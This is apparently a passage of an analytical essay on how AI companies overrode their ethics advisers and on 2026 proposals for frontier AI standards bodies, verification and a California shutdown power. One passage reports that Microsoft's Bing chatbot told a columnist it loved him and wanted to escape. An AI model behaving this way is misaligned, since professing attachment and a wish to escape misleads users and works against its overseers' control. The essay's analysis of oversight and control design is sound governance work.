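Smith has a reasonable case that the trial doesn't contradict the board's advice. The board had said that Axon should not use face recognition until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups, and had left open whether its use could ever be justified after that. But the board no longer existed in 2025, so it could not judge whether Axon had met the condition. Advisers who recommend delaying a technology should also say who will decide when the delay can end.

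### Google's council of nine days

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, said the council would review Google's AI projects and plans (MIT Technology Review, 2019). The council's eight members could make recommendations on subjects such as face recognition (Reuters, *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council*, 2019) and were due to meet four times that year (Adams, *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, 2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice.

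Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James from the company's AI ethics council. They objected to what they described as the anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views of James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*).

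Google explained the decision in a short note added to its post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). It wrote that the council could not work as the company wanted "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. The note did not mention James or the letter.

Google may have thought that either keeping or removing James would cause a longer fight, and a council that many employees distrusted would have struggled to get honest answers from them. Still, the company gave up eight advisers because of a dispute that mainly concerned one. Axon faced a similar problem a year earlier, when civil rights groups criticised its ethics board and most of the campaigners it had invited declined to join. The board's initial members suggested further candidates, and the board ratified them. This didn't satisfy every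 critic, but it gave the members some say over who joined them.

### Bing's early test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release (NZ Herald).

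Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the test did use GPT-4, that it had bypassed the safety board, and that OpenAI had advised against it. Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, also reports that Microsoft later confirmed what it had first denied. Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives the same account of the missing approval. That account is probably right, although it isn't clear whether the safety board could have ordered Microsoft to stop.

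Microsoft's reasons for going ahead are also unclear. OpenAI later warned the company that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft still launched the new Bing in early 2023. The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape, and Microsoft limited its responses. Users in India appear to have seen similar behaviour months earlier (Fortune, 2023). Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian tests or what it had learned from them.

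The known harm was mostly embarrassment, but a review before release is meant to happen when nobody yet knows how serious the harm will be. If Microsoft had skipped a review of a model that could break into computer networks, the safety board might again have learned about it from the people affected.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a six-member board that could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Several directors had stopped trusting him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he had told them that the joint safety board had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He had not told them about a test in India, and they were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund. One director, Helen Toner, later said that he had not told the board in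 advance about ChatGPT's launch (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Some directors also relied on staff memos that, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), listed alleged deceptions and manipulations.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. On legal advice, it said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The firing shocked many investors and executives. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company. The staff revolted, and Altman returned as chief executive within days.

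Altman thought the directors had caused the crisis and left him to resolve it, and he demanded the resignations of those who had moved to fire him. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their seats, leaving Adam D'Angelo as the only original member. The departing directors made an investigation of the allegations against Altman a condition of leaving. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the new directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors, and sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal.

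OpenAI's directors had the legal authority and the votes to remove Altman, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. They had explained the decision to both groups in a single sentence. A fuller statement might have won some of them over, but employees who held shares in OpenAI had a financial reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release, could face the same pressure if a halt threatened the value of those shares.

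Toner gave her account of the missing notice about ChatGPT six months after the firing, too late to affect the outcome. She and McCauley also argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune (2024)). They had lost the dispute and may have wanted to justify their decision, but few other people have tried to use such a power.

### Adult content and the well-being council

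On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of eight experts on mental health and technology. Their role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff (The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*).

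The council unanimously opposed OpenAI's adult mode, according to reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Its members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly find ways to reach the adult material (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). OpenAI's age-detection system mistook minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If all of them went through the system, it would let in about 12 million.

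OpenAI kept working on the feature but planned to limit it to text at launch. Altman defended it by saying the company was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*) and wanted to treat adults like adults. The Decoder reports that he also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to work on other products first, that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay, and that it still planned to release the feature. The council's advice may have been a factor, but this is unclear because "internal concerns" could mean the council's warnings, the staff's, or both.

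Altman's argument addresses only part of the advice. How much risk adults may take with their own emotions is partly a question of values, on which mental health experts have no special authority. But the 12 per cent error rate concerns children, so the principle of treating adults like adults doesn't apply to it.

### What failed in each case

| Case | Power on paper | What failed |
|---|---|---|
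| Axon's drones | To discuss risky products early and give advice | Axon broke its promise to consult, and nobody could enforce it |
| Google's council | To make recommendations | Google could close the council whenever it liked |
| Bing in India | To review systems before release | Microsoft reportedly went ahead without approval and faced no known penalty |
| Altman's dismissal | To fire the chief executive | The board could not hold out against staff and investors |
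| Adult content | To give advice | OpenAI could carry on despite unanimous opposition |

A lack of published reasons made several of these failures worse. Axon explained why it wanted to build school drones but not why it rejected its advisers' vote against a much smaller trial. OpenAI's directors had a long list of complaints but published almost nothing, so companies that ignore their advisers are not the only ones that fail to explain their decisions.

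The remedies also differ. Fixed terms might have protected Google's council, but a duty to consult would not have helped, because Google closed the council before there was anything to consult it about. Axon's board already had a right to early consultation, so it needed someone to enforce that right, such as an arbitrator who could delay an announcement. The joint safety board needed control over something Microsoft needed. If OpenAI had been able to withhold a model until the safety board approved it, Microsoft would have had to wait, but OpenAI would have been enforcing the rule against its largest investor.

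The well-being council could have had the right to delay the feature until OpenAI's age checks met an agreed error rate, while OpenAI still decided what adults could see. This power might be easier to get than a veto. A veto is the more obvious remedy, but a company that has to give its advisers one will probably choose more agreeable advisers.

Five cases can't show how often companies override their advisers. Unlike the US Food and Drug Administration, companies rarely make their advisers' votes public, and the cases that become public are the more dramatic ones. Members of Axon's ethics board had non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a product once Axon had announced it, but not one that never reached production. If the board had persuaded Axon to drop a dangerous product, the public might never have heard about it.

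Failures can also stay hidden when exit agreements discourage employees from speaking. Fortune reported that Kokotajlo gave up his shares in OpenAI so that its exit agreement would not bind him. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed. A colleague who needed the money might have signed the agreement and said nothing about Bing.

The cases show that a written power can fail in practice, because Axon's promise and the OpenAI board's right to dismiss Altman were both in writing when they were needed. They don't show that the advisers were right. Axon's drones might have saved lives, as four members of its own board believed, and Altman's critics have not proved all of their allegations.

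Ryan Calo, who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop because commercial pressure can easily override it. Legal backing would have helped most at Axon and Microsoft, where a regulator could have punished a company for skipping a required review. It would have helped OpenAI's directors much less, because they already had the legal authority to remove Altman as chief executive, and a court order confirming his removal would not have brought the staff back to work.

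## The standards bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

The main proposals of 2026 differ on whether a standards body needs legal backing. Google DeepMind's co-founder wants a private standards body under federal oversight, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one without federal oversight. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a public agency. California has passed a law on independent verification, and its governor wants a much stricter one. Most of these plans give more detail on testing models than on settling disputes about the results.

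### Hassabis's body under federal oversight

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a Standards Body for the most capable models. It would be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and models that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the American market.

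The essay gives board seats to independent technical experts and open-source representatives without specifying how many, so a board with two professors and 13 company employees might satisfy it. In an interview, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. It would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and people from industry, government and open-source projects. The essay doesn't specify who would appoint the directors or judge their independence.

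Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis does not say whether fees would be compulsory, so a company might be able to stop paying after a strict test.

At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies that have to take them. Later it would build its own tests, which developers could not see in advance. This would fix the problem in the earlier example, where models had trained on the simulated networks. But the first tests, over which companies would have the most influence, will probably shape what everyone regards as a normal pass mark.

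Hassabis suggests updating the tests quarterly to begin with. That suits the technology much better than ISO's timetable, but the comment period and enquiry vote at ISO/IEC together take 20 weeks, longer than the 13 weeks in a quarter. The body would have to consult far fewer people or give them far less time, and the essay doesn't describe how it would do so.

The essay also does not specify whether the board could reject or rewrite the experts' tests. It sets no voting threshold and no duty to give reasons. It does not name the agency that would oversee the body, so we can't tell whether that agency could rewrite a weak test, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules, or only send it back.

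Hassabis writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", a power that FINRA does not have. The largest gap is that he does not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. If the board decided, directors from AI companies might vote on how fast their own employers could work. If a federal agency decided, the president would have a large say. A slowdown would affect every leading developer at once, so it needs a clearer decision rule than a delay to one model does.

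The choice of benchmarks matters for a similar reason, since models below the frontier would be exempt. If the benchmarks measured general ability, the body might never test a small company's model that was excellent at breaking into networks but mediocre at everything else. Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label because it carries prestige. That may be true of a start-up looking for customers, but Google and OpenAI are already well known.

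### The companies' plan for a body of their own

The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan reports that they made no progress because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, Sam Altman said the leading labs had to create a body even without government backing, and a working group has met several times since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that the talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

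The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would mainly write practical benchmarks for safety commitments the three companies have already made publicly. The companies were also considering whether SAFA should test models itself.

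Starting from existing commitments is quick, but it could leave the most important decisions with the companies. If a developer had promised to hold back only models that break into at least 60 per cent of simulated networks, SAFA's experts could design a good test of whether a model reaches that limit, but they would need a separate power to lower the limit to 30 per cent.

When the plan became public in September, the companies had not announced who would sit on SAFA's board, how it would vote, or whether it would have to explain rejecting its experts' advice. But they had started looking for a chief executive. ETV Bharat reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office. Either would bring useful knowledge of government. But a candidate ought to ask who could dismiss them, because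 a chief executive whom the three companies can fire at any time will find it hard to delay a model from any of them.

Aiden Gomez (as The Straits Times spells his name), the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so he has a commercial reason to object, but his concern is reasonable. A test that costs $5 million to run would barely affect Google but could use up much of a small developer's safety budget. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would help, but only if the largest companies don't decide where the frontier begins.

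Meta objects to any industry-wide coordination. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and that no private or public body should govern them all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Yet within days of the report of these views, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, whose signatories agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Meta therefore seems to object more to a body with authority over it than to meeting with its rivals.

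If Meta stays out, SAFA will have a problem that better board rules can't solve. Suppose its experts recommend holding back an OpenAI model for three months. Meta could sell a similar model during those months, and OpenAI would reasonably complain that the delay had driven away customers without making anyone safer. The more often this happened, the harder the members would push for easier tests.

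### A federal agency or a federal adviser

Amodei wants the government to have the final say over the release of frontier models. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he compared these models to aeroplanes and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. He wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards.

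Computing power is easier to measure than a model's ability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the limit. Hassabis's benchmarks would be more likely to identify that model, provided they tested for the danger it posed.

The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay adds a duty to give reasons. Developers would regularly engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish its concerns. The developer would still choose the evaluator, and would probably pay it, so a company could look for a lenient one.

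An agency like the FAA would give companies no board seats, which removes one way for them to override experts, but it would not remove political pressure. If Gadinis is right that nearly every federal agency now answers to the White House, a president could tell the agency to approve a model its experts wanted to delay. Anthropic also joined the talks on SAFA, which fits Amodei's view if SAFA writes tests that an agency later enforces, but would fit less well if politicians cited SAFA as proof that they don't need an agency.

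OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, would give the government much less power over releases. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already evaluates models. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and how it responded.

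This resembles Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board. A law would make it harder for a developer to avoid replying to the findings, but OpenAI's plan doesn't specify what an adequate reply would contain. A developer could probably reply only that it had considered the findings carefully, then release the model the same day.

OpenAI also wants a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry already doubt that CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine complex models, so it could miss deadlines often. A government could therefore weaken oversight by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the rules.

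| | Hassabis's body | SAFA | Amodei's agency | OpenAI's plan for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | A board with independent experts and open-source representatives, numbers unspecified | Unspecified | Public officials | A director who reports to a cabinet member |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Unspecified, presumably the companies | Probably developers, for the evaluators | Congress |
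| Who drafts the tests | The body, at first in consultation with developers | SAFA | Presumably the agency | CAISI |
| Who can override advice to delay a model | Unspecified | Unspecified | The agency | The developer |
| Who owes reasons | Unspecified | Unspecified | The evaluator, in a published review | The developer, in a published response |
| Which agency stands above it | Unspecified | None | It is the agency | The Commerce Department or another department |

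### How California's SB 813 lost its commission

California has gone further than the federal government by passing a law. The official summaries of the bill's versions before it passed, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describe three quite different arrangements.

An early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organisation would have applied with its own plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, and the attorney general would have set minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules. The organisations could then have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer qualified.

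Developers would have had a strong reason to seek a certificate, because in a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Several private regulators might have competed for the same developers, and the one with the easiest test could have attracted the most. The attorney general could have refused to renew that regulator's designation, but perhaps only after it had issued lenient certificates for three years.

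By June 2026 the bill no longer relied on private regulators to set the rules. It would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission with seven members. The governor would have appointed five of them:

- someone from an AI business with more than 100 workers
- someone from an AI business with fewer than 100
- an academic with experience of AI safety research
- a representative of civil society
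- a representative of workers

The other two seats belonged to the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose. Members would have served renewable four-year terms. The businesses would have needed two allies to reach a majority of four, whereas companies hold every seat at the Frontier Model Forum. But one governor could have chosen most of the commission and declined to reappoint a member who wrote strict standards.

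The commission would have written minimum standards for obeying state law and advanced standards for models that went well beyond it. It would have had to convene working groups and let independent experts submit advanced standards for it to evaluate. It would have been a governing board that could amend expert drafts and act without them. The Assembly committee's summary lists no supermajority rule and no duty to explain why the commission rejected an expert's submission. The bill would have required a review of every standard at least once a year, which is far better than IEEE's ten-year interval. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

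The version that became law on 9 September 2026 has no commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and to develop and revise its procedures and criteria.

The change from developing standards to identifying them may matter more than the loss of the commission. To qualify, a verification organisation must have shown expertise in assessing risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" behind its assessment. Two organisations could therefore examine the same model with different tests. One might use simulated networks with up-to-date software and report that the model broke into 18 per cent of them, while the other might use older software and report 75 per cent. Nobody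 has to reconcile the two results unless the agency steps in.

| | Early version | June 2026 version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Each private regulator's own managers | Seven commissioners | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who pays | Fees from the private regulators cover the state's costs | Unspecified in the committee's summary | Unspecified in the official summary |
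| Who drafts | The private regulators, above a state minimum | The commission, with working groups | The agency identifies standards, and verifiers identify metrics |
| Who can override | The attorney general, by ending a designation | The commission | The agency |
| Are reasons owed | An annual report | No duty listed | A report to the Legislature on the working groups' findings |
| Who stands above | The attorney general | The Business and Consumer Services Agency | The governor and the Legislature |

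The report to the Legislature gives working groups a little protection. If they favoured a strict standard and the agency chose a lax one, legislators could compare the two. But the agency writes the report and could mention an awkward finding only briefly. Letting each working group attach its own text to the report would be an easy improvement.

This law gives verification organisations no power to stop a release. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes their role as reviewing models and recommending ways to address the risks they find. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These laws may make it easier for developers to find competent advisers, but developers can ignore the advice.

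### The stricter plan of November 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for something stronger within weeks. His executive order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendation is that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards that every AI company must follow.

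This would reverse the approach of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under SB 53, companies design their own ways to manage risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. A developer that sets its own limit at 60 per cent can comply with SB 53 by being honest about it, whereas the November plan would let the state set the limit at 30 per cent.

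Licensed verification organisations would turn California's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. These private testers would make many of the technical choices, so the state would need its own engineers to check the tests.

The report recommends several ways to make developers have less influence over testers. The state would license testers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the labs. If the state chose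 the tester, a strict one would have less reason to worry about losing its next contract. Developers would still pay fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

One recommendation is an emergency shutdown power, which would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. None of the national proposals explains how an override would end in this much detail.

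According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI by limiting how much computing power a company can devote to it. He thinks the plan needs to take effect within three to six months, or nine at most, because AI systems may soon do nearly all the work of building their successors. If he is right, a standards body that spends two years choosing its board would start work too late. The short timeline is also a reason to write the voting and appeal rules carefully now, since nobody will have time to fix them during an emergency.

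The report shows how hard it can be to tell whose advice prevailed. CalMatters describes the recommendations as the work of a four-person expert panel, whose members include Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office. But the governor's announcement says that the agency developed the report after consulting the panel and the emergency office, which would make the experts advisers and the agency the decision-maker. The announcement does not separate the panel's advice from the agency's conclusions, so readers cannot tell from it whether the experts wanted something stricter.

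The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. It was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. OpenAI's June plan would have Congress override state laws on the same dangers, which could replace the state's power to issue orders with recommendations from CAISI. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to do this soon and that a court challenge is the bigger threat.

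### One disputed release under two designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. The model breaks into 14 of 40 simulated networks, or 35 per cent, and the limit is 30 per cent. The experts recommend a three-month delay so that the developer can add safeguards. Other AI companies object that the simulated networks are unrealistically weak, partly because they expect their own next models to score about the same.

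If the developer treated 30 days as the maximum under Hassabis's design, it could hand over the model on 30 January at the earliest. If testing took three weeks, the experts would report on 20 February, and the board would have nine days to decide.

Hassabis has not set the board's size or its voting rule, so imagine 15 directors: eight independent experts, four company employees, two government officials and one open-source representative. The experts and officials support the delay, and the other five oppose it. The vote is ten to five, but the result depends on the rule:

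- If a simple majority can adopt the recommendation, it passes with two votes to spare.
- If adoption takes more than two-thirds of the board, it needs 11 votes and fails by one.
- If rejection takes more than two-thirds, the five opponents are six votes short, and the recommendation stands.

An independent majority can therefore lose to company directors and one ally if the founders choose the wrong threshold. During the voluntary stage, the developer could release the model on 1 March even if it lost the vote. SAFA could stay at that stage permanently unless its members signed contracts letting it impose a delay.

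Once passing the tests became compulsory, the developer could not release the model in the United States with a score of 35 per cent, which would give the objectors a reason to change the test. At the next quarterly update they could propose a limit of 40 per cent, and under a simple-majority rule they would need only three more directors to agree. A federal agency with the SEC's powers could restore the old limit, but SAFA would have no such agency above it.

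Under California's November plan, the other companies would have no vote. A licensed tester would assess the model during development, so it might find the problem in November instead of February. It would send its full findings to the state. The objecting companies could still argue that the networks were too weak, and they might be right. But they would have to persuade officials or lobby the Legislature for a laxer standard, which takes longer than appealing to a fellow director.

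The state's position is strong only if the baseline standards let it hold back a model that fails. The shutdown power would probably not help. California law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, for example through a cyberattack. A disputed score on simulated networks is weak evidence that such an event is imminent, and a judge might well suspend a shutdown order. The state would have a much better case if the model had already broken into a real hospital, but the experts had recommended the delay to prevent such a break-in.
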